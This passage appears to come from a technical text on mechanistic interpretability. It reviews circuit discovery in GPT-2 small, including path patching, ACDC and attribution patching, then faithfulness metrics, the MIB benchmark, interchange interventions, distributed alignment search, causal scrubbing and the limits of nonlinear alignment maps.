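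| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" → word after first "John" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | End → second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | End → "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
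| Negative name mover heads | 2 | End → "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Varied | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. For the new prompts, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and neither of the original names was a better answer than the other. By path patching from each head directly to the logits, they found three heads that strongly supported the right answer and two that strongly opposed it.

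The three supporting heads are the name-copying heads from Zhang and Nanda's experiments. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the representations of names by each head's weight matrices. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two opposing heads behave the same way with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

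The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four earlier heads, which mostly attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John". When they patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John".

To find out what the four heads pass on, the researchers built prompts in which the repeated name changed but its position did not, and others in which the position changed. They patched the four heads' outputs from these prompts into ordinary runs. The resulting logit difference was close to

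2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

P is 1 if the outputs carry the right position for the repeated name and −1 if they carry the other name's position. T is 1 for the right name, −1 for the other one and 0 for an unrelated name. When P and T were both −1, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". The heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, its identity.

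Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads then identified the duplicate token and induction heads, and path patching into the keys of the induction heads identified the previous token heads. Making the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads carry the wrong position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

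### What came from looking and what from patching

Wang and colleagues used interventions to determine which heads belonged in the circuit and which later heads they acted on. Attention patterns suggested most of the heads' roles and were sometimes the basis for classifying them. For example, after path patching identified four heads that acted on the S-inhibition heads' values, the researchers sorted these into duplicate token heads and induction heads by where they attended. They examined both types further on sequences of random tokens, again mostly through attention. They say they lacked the time to check the weights to see whether the duplicate token heads detect duplicates.

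The evidence for the position signal is much stronger, because changing one specific piece of information shifted the output by a predictable amount.

The study did not establish why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or explain the role of the MLP layers, which the researchers left intact throughout. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together destroyed the model's performance, so the 26 heads are not the whole circuit.

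If the model avoids whichever name is repeated, as the proposed mechanism implies, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the broad idea of duplicate detection more than the details.

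The researchers discovered the backup heads unexpectedly, when they ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads had taken over. They classed the eight with the largest effects as backup heads, using a somewhat arbitrary cut-off of 2%. Four of these behave much like name movers in the intact model, while others copy both names or track the subject. One of the negative heads even began to support the right answer after the ablation. This is an early example of self-repair, and it means that the circuit that researchers find depends on what they have already ablated.

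### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its mean activation on the sentences with three names. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when only C is intact. C∖K is the circuit with the heads in K ablated as well. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
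- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The OR network, whose output is 1 if A or B is 1, shows why faithfulness is not enough. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, but it is not complete, because ablating A leaves the circuit empty while the full network can still produce the output through B. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, because ablating A changes the output once B is gone, even though ablating A alone has no effect. The definition of minimality therefore allows other heads to be missing when a head is tested.

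The 26-head circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, but some barely passed, with an effect of about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test completeness on each, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's was small when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both. But when they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is not complete.

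A reduced circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and the heads with diffuse attention patterns came within 0.1 of the full model. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would be the better explanation. Tests that removed components at random showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit, though both failed about equally badly under the worst-case search.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out another weakness of the faithfulness score. The score compares averages, so errors on different prompts can cancel. If the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, a circuit that gives 8 on one and 0 on the other gets a perfect score. They recommend measuring the error on each prompt before averaging.

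### Pruning one edge at a time

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still chooses the prompts, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the level of detail. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

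1. Start with H, a copy of the model's full graph.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. If this increases the distance between H's predictions and the full model's by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The distance is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same.

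ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a plausible year. All 68 belonged to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the name task, one run took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all of which were among Wang and colleagues' 26.

That run missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, along with many previously undocumented heads. With the logit difference in place of the KL divergence, it never found them. Searching for a high logit difference favors removing heads that lower it, and some of the small circuits ACDC returned had a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

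The order of testing can also matter. In the OR network, ACDC would remove whichever of the two inputs it tested first, since the other is enough, and then keep the second, so the circuit it returned would be faithful but missing half the mechanism.

Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers whose weights came from a compiler, so the true circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. When it instead replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, the area under its ROC curve (1 is perfect) was 0.68 for one transformer and 0.20 for the other. On most of the real language tasks, however, zero ablation did worse than corrupted prompts.

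### Estimating every patch from gradients

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, and larger models have far more. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching all these edges.

Let e be what an edge carries on the clean prompt and e′ what it carries on the corrupted one. Let L(λ) be the metric when the edge carries e + λ(e′ − e) and the rest of the input is clean. The true effect of patching the edge is L(1) − L(0). By the chain rule, the slope of L at λ = 0 is (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e. If L is close to a straight line, the slope at the start gives the whole change:

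L(1) − L(0) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. For an edge from u to v, e is u's output, and ∂L/∂e is the gradient with respect to v's input, because u's output is one of the terms summed to form that input. One forward pass on each prompt gives e and e′ for every edge, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

The approximation fails when L is nonlinear. In the earlier example, the head writes a = 9 for a plural subject and a = 5 for a singular one, and the score is y = a + max(0, a − 6). Patching from plural to singular changes y by −7, but the slope at 9 is 2, so attribution patching estimates −4 · 2 = −8. In the other direction, the true effect is +7, but the slope at 5 is 1, so the estimate is +4.

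Attribution patching fails worst where the metric L is flat. If the metric were y = min(a, 6), changing a from 9 to 5 would lower y by 1, but the slope at 9 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero. The KL divergence between the patched and the original model always has this problem because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Every gradient there is zero, so attribution patching doesn't work with it.

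Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patching in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, keeping the edges with the highest estimates recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

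Attribution patching can choose edges well without accurately estimating the size of their effects, because the choice requires only a rough ranking. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that a circuit is more accurate. The researchers recommend using attribution patching to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better in their test than attribution patching alone.

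### The integrated-gradients correction

Integrated gradients can score an edge as well as an input, and this corrects for curvature:

L(1) − L(0) = (e′ − e) · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂e dλ

with the gradient taken at e + λ(e′ − e). This is exact. In the first example, the slope is 2 for three quarters of the way from 9 to 5 and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.75, and −4 · 1.75 = −7. In the flat example, the average slope is 0.25 and the result is −1, as it should be.

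Doing this separately for each edge would bring back the cost that attribution patching avoids. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the two prompts. They mix the clean and corrupted embeddings in m steps, run the model on each mixture, and average the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∂L/∂zᵥ is the gradient at v's input for the k-th mixture. Five steps were enough in practice. The score for a single edge is still an estimate, because all activations change together from one mixture to the next. But a zero gradient at the starting point no longer forces the score to zero, so the method works with the KL divergence.

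On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found this way were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. Circuits from real patching were sometimes more faithful than either. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful, a reason to distrust comparisons that count only shared components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

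Even exact scores for single edges would leave out interactions between them. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of changing one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component. It trains a second network to recognise circuits across many models and tasks. In preliminary results, this network is competitive with methods that start from scratch each time.

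### When the score depends on the test

All these methods aim at faithfulness, which turns out to be a less stable target than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to insert
- at which token positions
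- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made the same choices. The accompanying experiments showed that small, seemingly harmless changes in these choices can alter a circuit's score considerably.

Wang and colleagues' circuit is their main case. It specifies edges, but the original evaluation ablated heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place. The circuit was therefore tested with connections that it does not include.

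In Network 1 from the start of this section, a acts through b. Someone who wrongly believed that a acts through c could still propose a circuit containing a, b and c. Ablating all components outside the circuit would remove nothing, so it would score 100%. But ablating the edges the circuit leaves out would cut b off from a and c off from x, and y would drop from 2 to 0.

Copying clean activations for a circuit into a corrupted run is a weaker test of the circuit than running the clean prompt and corrupting every edge outside it. In the first test, part of the clean signal can travel onwards through edges outside the circuit. The second test blocks those routes, so the clean signal can reach the output only through the circuit.

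Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Replacing one name with another tests which components determine the name the model produces, whereas zeroing the activations also tests which components make it produce a name at all. A circuit can be right for one test and wrong for the other. This seems correct, and it means that "87% faithful" means little without a description of the test. The scores can still show that one circuit does better than another under the same test, so they aren't arbitrary.

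Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such criteria into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is free of unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Synthetic circuits, deliberately built into the model, matched the ideal, while circuits that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. Since the tests can identify real circuits, the mixed results probably mean either that the discovered circuits are inaccurate or that trained models don't divide so neatly into circuits.

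### A common benchmark

It was hard to tell which search method was best because every study used its own test. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardised the prompts, their corrupted versions and the metrics. Its four tasks are the name task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

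The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The researchers also trained a fifth transformer to implement a known circuit for the name task, so that they could check the edges directly. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the name prompts right but no more than 9% on any other task, so there is little point in looking for its circuits for the other tasks.

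Faithfulness is again a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A method has to supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With k for the share of edges that a circuit keeps, the benchmark computes

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is zero if the circuits match the model at every size. If f is 0.7 for half the circuit sizes and 1.3 for the other half, CPR is 1, which is a good score, but CMD is 0.3. A method that leaves out negative heads can score well on CPR because its circuits outperform the model. CMD penalises this, so it is better for studying how the model itself works.

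Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask performed best at finding circuits. A learned mask gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, which mixes its clean and corrupted activations, and training pushes as many weights as possible to 0 while preserving the behaviour. The approximate methods have therefore performed well compared with methods that need more compute. On a separate track, which tests whether methods can locate a specific concept inside an activation, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons.

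Later in 2025, other teams competed on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well for circuits: combining several search methods, as *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) did, and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Their success suggests that much of the error in any single ranking is noise.

These scores measure whether a method finds the right components, not whether anyone can explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that the search is increasingly automatic, while explaining the components still largely takes human analysis. It proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt this explanation. For the name task, ACDC could return heads in minutes, but people designed the experiments that showed what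 a head does, such as avoiding the position of the repeated name.

### Larger models

Most of the detailed circuits come from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads affect the logits directly. Not all of these heads attend to the names, so the mechanism may be more complex than in GPT-2 small.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads. They used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model should continue with a larger number. In GPT-2 small, keeping two heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour on this task, and keeping eight recovered 98%. They measured which heads use the first number in both models, but did not work out a full mechanism, as Wang and colleagues had for names. Later in 2023,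 Syed and colleagues wrote that manual methods had not yet produced end-to-end circuits in larger models, and cited work by Lieberum and colleagues on how Chinchilla, a much larger model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions.

Automatic search can run on models as large as the benchmark's 8-billion-parameter Llama. It is less clear whether the results become harder to interpret as models grow. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found that attention design predicted a circuit's shape better than model size did. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, stayed the same across inputs and broke cleanly when ablated. Circuits in similarly sized models with ordinary attention were more spread out and harder to disrupt.

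If this holds up, some newer and larger models may be easier to analyse than older ones. But six models is a small sample, and models with different attention designs usually also differ in their training data and other design choices. To show that the attention design is responsible, someone would have to train models that differ only in that design.

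## Testing a whole explanation by interchange interventions

A circuit lists the components behind a behaviour and the connections between them, but not necessarily what they compute. Claiming that a head carries the position of the repeated name, for example, is stronger than claiming that it affects the answer. To test the stronger claim, researchers write down the algorithm they think the network follows. They change one of its variables, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. If the outputs match for every variable and every change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

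### A prediction for every swap

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Suppose a researcher thinks the network first computes S = x + y and then S + z. She proposes that one group of neurons, L₁, carries S and another, L₂, carries z.

To test L₁, she takes (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In her algorithm, setting S to its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, she patches L₁ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If she is right, the output changes from 6 to 12. In the earlier network with the idle neuron, the same swap left the output at 6.

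This is activation patching with an exact prediction attached, and researchers call it an interchange intervention. The hypothesis about L₁ is correct if

C(a; S from a′) = N(a; L₁ from a′)

for every base a and every source a′, where C is the algorithm's output and N is the network's. With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs.

One pair is not enough, and (1, 2, 3) with (4, 5, 6) is a weak test because the swap would also give 12 if L₁ carried y + z instead (1 + 11). With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the output should be 12 if L₁ carries x + y and 15 if it carries y + z. The source (0, 3, 8) differs from the base in every digit, but its first two digits also add up to 3, so swapping it in should leave the output at 6. L₁ may well correlate with z, but if the later layers used that information, some swaps like these would give the wrong sum.

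A probe can't provide this evidence, because it would also find x + y in a neuron that has no effect on the output. A single importance score could show that L₁ matters, but not whether it carries x + y, y + z or something else.

If the equality also holds for z at L₂, the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The network may have far more connections than the algorithm. For example, every neuron in L₁ might receive input from z, but the algorithm can leave those connections out if they don't affect the sum.

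### Language inference, step by step

Geiger and colleagues then applied the method to the fine-tuned BERT model described earlier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm had generated the labels by comparing matching words, then combining the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. The researchers asked whether BERT had learned to follow the same steps.

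An LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network, learned the training examples almost perfectly but reached only 46.3% accuracy on new ones, compared with 88.5% for BERT.

For each intermediate step of the algorithm, the researchers tried many locations in 11 of BERT's 12 layers. At each location, they swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly. They did not expect every swap to match the algorithm, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which swaps between every pair matched it in both directions. For almost every step, they found a location with a substantial set. The sets for the LSTM were much smaller. For the relation between the two object phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase.

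Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT partly realised the causal structure of the algorithm and that the LSTM did not. The conclusion about BERT is reasonable, with some qualifications. The researchers chose each set of examples after seeing which swaps worked, so its size doesn't predict how the network will behave on new examples. They also required only one swap in the set to change the algorithm's output, so many of the others could be swaps that should leave the output unchanged.

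BERT's training data had also included pairs of phrases, labelled with the relations that the algorithm computes as intermediate steps. Without these examples, its accuracy was only 54.5%. The study therefore shows that BERT can represent such relations internally after training on them, which is less surprising than if it had learned them from whole sentences alone.

The comparison with the LSTM does little to explain why BERT succeeded, because the two networks differ in design and BERT was also pretrained on a large amount of text. The LSTM failed the task, so it would not be expected to implement an algorithm that solves it.

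### Interchange intervention accuracy

Later studies mostly report a simpler score, interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps tested

An accuracy of 100% on all possible swaps means that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under the proposed matching of variables to neurons. Lower scores are harder to interpret, as an example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrates. A tiny network receives p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

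h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This works for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher proposes that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. She takes p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and replaces h₁ in the base run with its value from the source run. Both variables should now be 1, so her algorithm predicts "true". But h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

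That is the only failure among the 16 possible swaps of h₁, so her accuracy is 94%, even though h₁ mixes p with q. Always answering "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts "true" for only four of the swaps. An interchange accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing.

### Variables spread over many neurons

The researcher had the right algorithm but looked for its variables in the individual coordinates h₁ and h₂, which are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If she rotates the pair back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, all 16 swaps match.

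In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and save the activation vector h at a chosen layer from each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Replace k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
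4. Multiply the result by R⁻¹ and let the network continue from there.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R to reduce the error.

Training changes only R, not the network's weights, and the researchers choose the layer and k themselves. A variable can now be spread across all the neurons in a layer, and each neuron can contribute to several variables.

The main experiment used a task from psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, and A, B, C, C is false. A small three-layer network learned this perfectly. The researchers tested three algorithms, which differ in what they compute before the final answer. For the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the learned rotations had these interchange accuracies (chance is about 50%):

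| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation, k = 8 (%) | Brute-force search over groups of neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100 | 60 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90 | 64 |
| Which object comes first | 52 | 50 |

A search limited to whole neurons would have missed almost all of the structure. The 90% in the second row shows that the search does not always find the best rotation. If one rotation separates both comparisons perfectly, it also separates the left one, so that row should have reached about 100%. A low score can therefore result from a failed search even when the variable is present.

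A high score can fit more than one explanation. In a second experiment, BERT had to judge sentence pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and in layer 9 its accuracy was 100%. But the researchers could also split the same part of the activation into one portion for each word, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT seemed to store the two words there and could have worked out their relation later. In the network that compared objects, the same kind of split reached only 51% accuracy, so that network had reduced the left pair to "same" or "different".

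The accuracies in both experiments are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. The published brute-force results for the two experiments are identical in all nine entries, which is probably a copying error.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing, a different test of whole explanations. Unlike an interchange test, which includes swaps that should change the output, causal scrubbing makes only changes that should not matter if the explanation is right, and it makes them all at once.

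The researcher has to state which components matter, what each one represents and how they connect. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input.
2. For each important component that feeds the output, pick a random input on which the component's proposed variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For the components that feed the output but supposedly don't matter, use activations from an unrelated random input.
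4. Treat each important component in the same way, with the input picked for it as its new reference, and continue back to the start of the network.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, and repeat for many reference inputs.

The result is a score for recovered performance:

recovered = (scrubbed − random) / (original − random)

Here "original" is the model's usual performance, and "random" is its performance when each output comes from an unrelated input. Every path gets its own copy of a component, as in path patching.

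With (1, 2, 3) as the adder's reference input, the activation of L₁ might come from (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and that of L₂ from (7, 7, 3). Everything else might come from (5, 9, 1). If the explanation is right, the output is still 6. In the network with idle neurons, the neuron that actually adds the numbers is unimportant according to this explanation, so it takes its value of 15 from (5, 9, 1). The output is then 15, and the explanation fails.

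In 2023, Geiger and colleagues listed causal scrubbing among the methods that the theory of causal abstraction unifies, but causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can disagree about the same hypothesis. Suppose a researcher studies the OR network, in which A and B both copy the input X, and wrongly thinks that the output is 1 only if both are 1. Causal scrubbing replaces each of A and B with its value on another input that has the same X. Since A and B copy X, their values stay the same, so the output doesn't change and the wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

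An interchange test exposes the mistake. With X = 0 as the base and X = 1 as the source, swapping in the source's value of A gives A = 1 and B = 0. The researcher's algorithm predicts 0, but the network outputs 1. Causal scrubbing never creates this combination, because A and B agree on every input.

Causal scrubbing can also reject a hypothesis that has passed a partial interchange test. Suppose the adder's output is L₁ + L₃, where L₃ is another copy of z, and L₂ has no effect. A researcher who believes that z travels through L₂ can swap L₁ and get the sums she predicted. Causal scrubbing puts an unrelated digit into L₃, and the sum comes out wrong. Swapping L₂ would also reveal the error, but researchers don't always test every variable. The BERT study tested each step of the algorithm separately and left the rest of the network unchanged.

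### What an unrestricted map can do

A rotation is only one way to re-describe an activation. The general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear description, and a network could in principle store a variable in a more complicated form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers replace the rotation with any invertible function, which they call an alignment map.

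They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
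- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Since the inputs are countable and each coordinate can be any real number, a single coordinate can identify the whole input. Every new coordinate the map produces does this, so any variable of the algorithm can be read from its own coordinate.

The map must also give the right answer after a swap. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), the source input is (4, 5, 9), and we replace the base's coordinate for the proposed variable with the source's. No ordinary input produces this mixture of coordinates, so the network's normal behaviour does not determine which activation the mixture should represent. If the hypothesis is that the variable is x + y, the inverse map can send the mixture to an unused activation that makes the network output 12. If the hypothesis is y + z, another map can choose an activation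 that gives 15. Both hypotheses therefore pass on every pair, regardless of how the network actually adds.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task. Under that assumption, it implies that the test can't distinguish between two algorithms that give the same answers by different steps, even though the purpose of the test is to do so. It doesn't imply that an addition algorithm is an abstraction of a network that can't add, or that the test would accept an algorithm that gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as a form of extreme overfitting.

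### Perfect scores from random networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps to see what happens in practice. One set of experiments used the indirect object task and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the order is A, B, B, and the answer is A. If Juana is the giver, the order is A, B, A, and the answer is B. A swap should therefore make the model choose the name that fits the source's pattern.

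The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the new coordinates at the middle layer. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task after full training. The researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately than with their random versions.

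As in a BERT with random weights, different prompts still produce different activations. The map was trained on a million swaps, and from that many examples it could learn which activations lead to which name, even though the model had not learned the task.

The object-matching task, the main test case, gave similar results. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. With linear maps, it fell sharply by the third layer, as in the earlier study, which could have been taken to mean that the network no longer represented the two comparisons there. On a random network, the most flexible map still reached more than 80% accuracy.

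But for one algorithm, whose variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with the nonlinear map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with more than 99% accuracy, but it never exceeded 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. A real map has limited capacity, so in practice the test can still reject some hypotheses.

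### Keeping the map linear

The obvious reply is to go back to linear maps. They were much more informative in the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Because of this result, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the view that the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify the inference formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

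The case for linear maps depends on how networks store information. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, as a counterexample. Both papers cite the same study by Engels and colleagues, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes the features in that study as linear and multidimensional. That description seems better for this purpose, because a rotation can align the circle's plane with two coordinates, which researchers can then swap like any other variable. Small recurrent networks provide clearer examples of nonlinear storage, so it would be risky to assume that language models never use it.

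Linear maps can also mislead. The 2023 study by Geiger and colleagues tested learned rotations on random networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large random layer contains so many directions that some happen to change the output in the intended way. The researchers took these results as reassurance that the method can't create new behaviour from nothing, but modern language models have very large layers, where the same problem could arise.

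*Parasite Features* (2026) takes the objection further. It gives conditions under which linear maps find "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable. More expressive maps are more likely to find them. In one grammatical task, a more expressive map could make the gender of a subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But plain rotations failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more expressive map. The paper therefore recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, then checking whether each apparent pathway is parasitic. This is sensible advice, but it means that interchange accuracy alone can't show whether the hypothesis is right. A separate literature covers a related problem, in which a patched direction activates a normally dormant pathway.

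### Limiting complexity and changing the names

Another reply is to allow nonlinear maps but count their complexity against them. As training of the largest Pythia model progressed, maps with only one or two layers eventually reached perfect accuracy, while the random version of the model needed a deeper map. So the simplest map that works reveals something about training. But it is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never agreed on a rule, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to make the trade-off here.

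Researchers can avoid setting a fixed limit by comparing the trained network with random ones, as they have done for probes. If a map of a certain size scores 100% on both, the score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

Testing on new inputs also helps, but they must differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. In the main experiments with names, the training and test sets shared no sentences but did share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names in the 410-million-parameter model, even a complex map could no longer align the random version with the algorithm. The trained model still reached perfect accuracy with a nonlinear map and fairly high accuracy with a linear one. The perfect scores from random models therefore seem to have depended on training the map on the same names used in the test.

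Testing on new inputs is the most convincing of the replies, because it separates the trained model from the random one without assuming anything about how the model stores the variable. But it does not always work. In the object-matching task, the test inputs were freshly sampled vectors, and the flexible map still scored above 80% on a random network. The map can't have memorised those inputs, but the task may be easy enough for it to learn the algorithm itself, which testing on new inputs can't rule out.

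The experiment with new names also did not address the theorem's main problem, which concerns two algorithms for one network, because it compared two networks under one algorithm. Showing that held-out names help with that problem too would require fitting maps for several rival algorithms that all solve the name task, and finding that only one map still works on new names.

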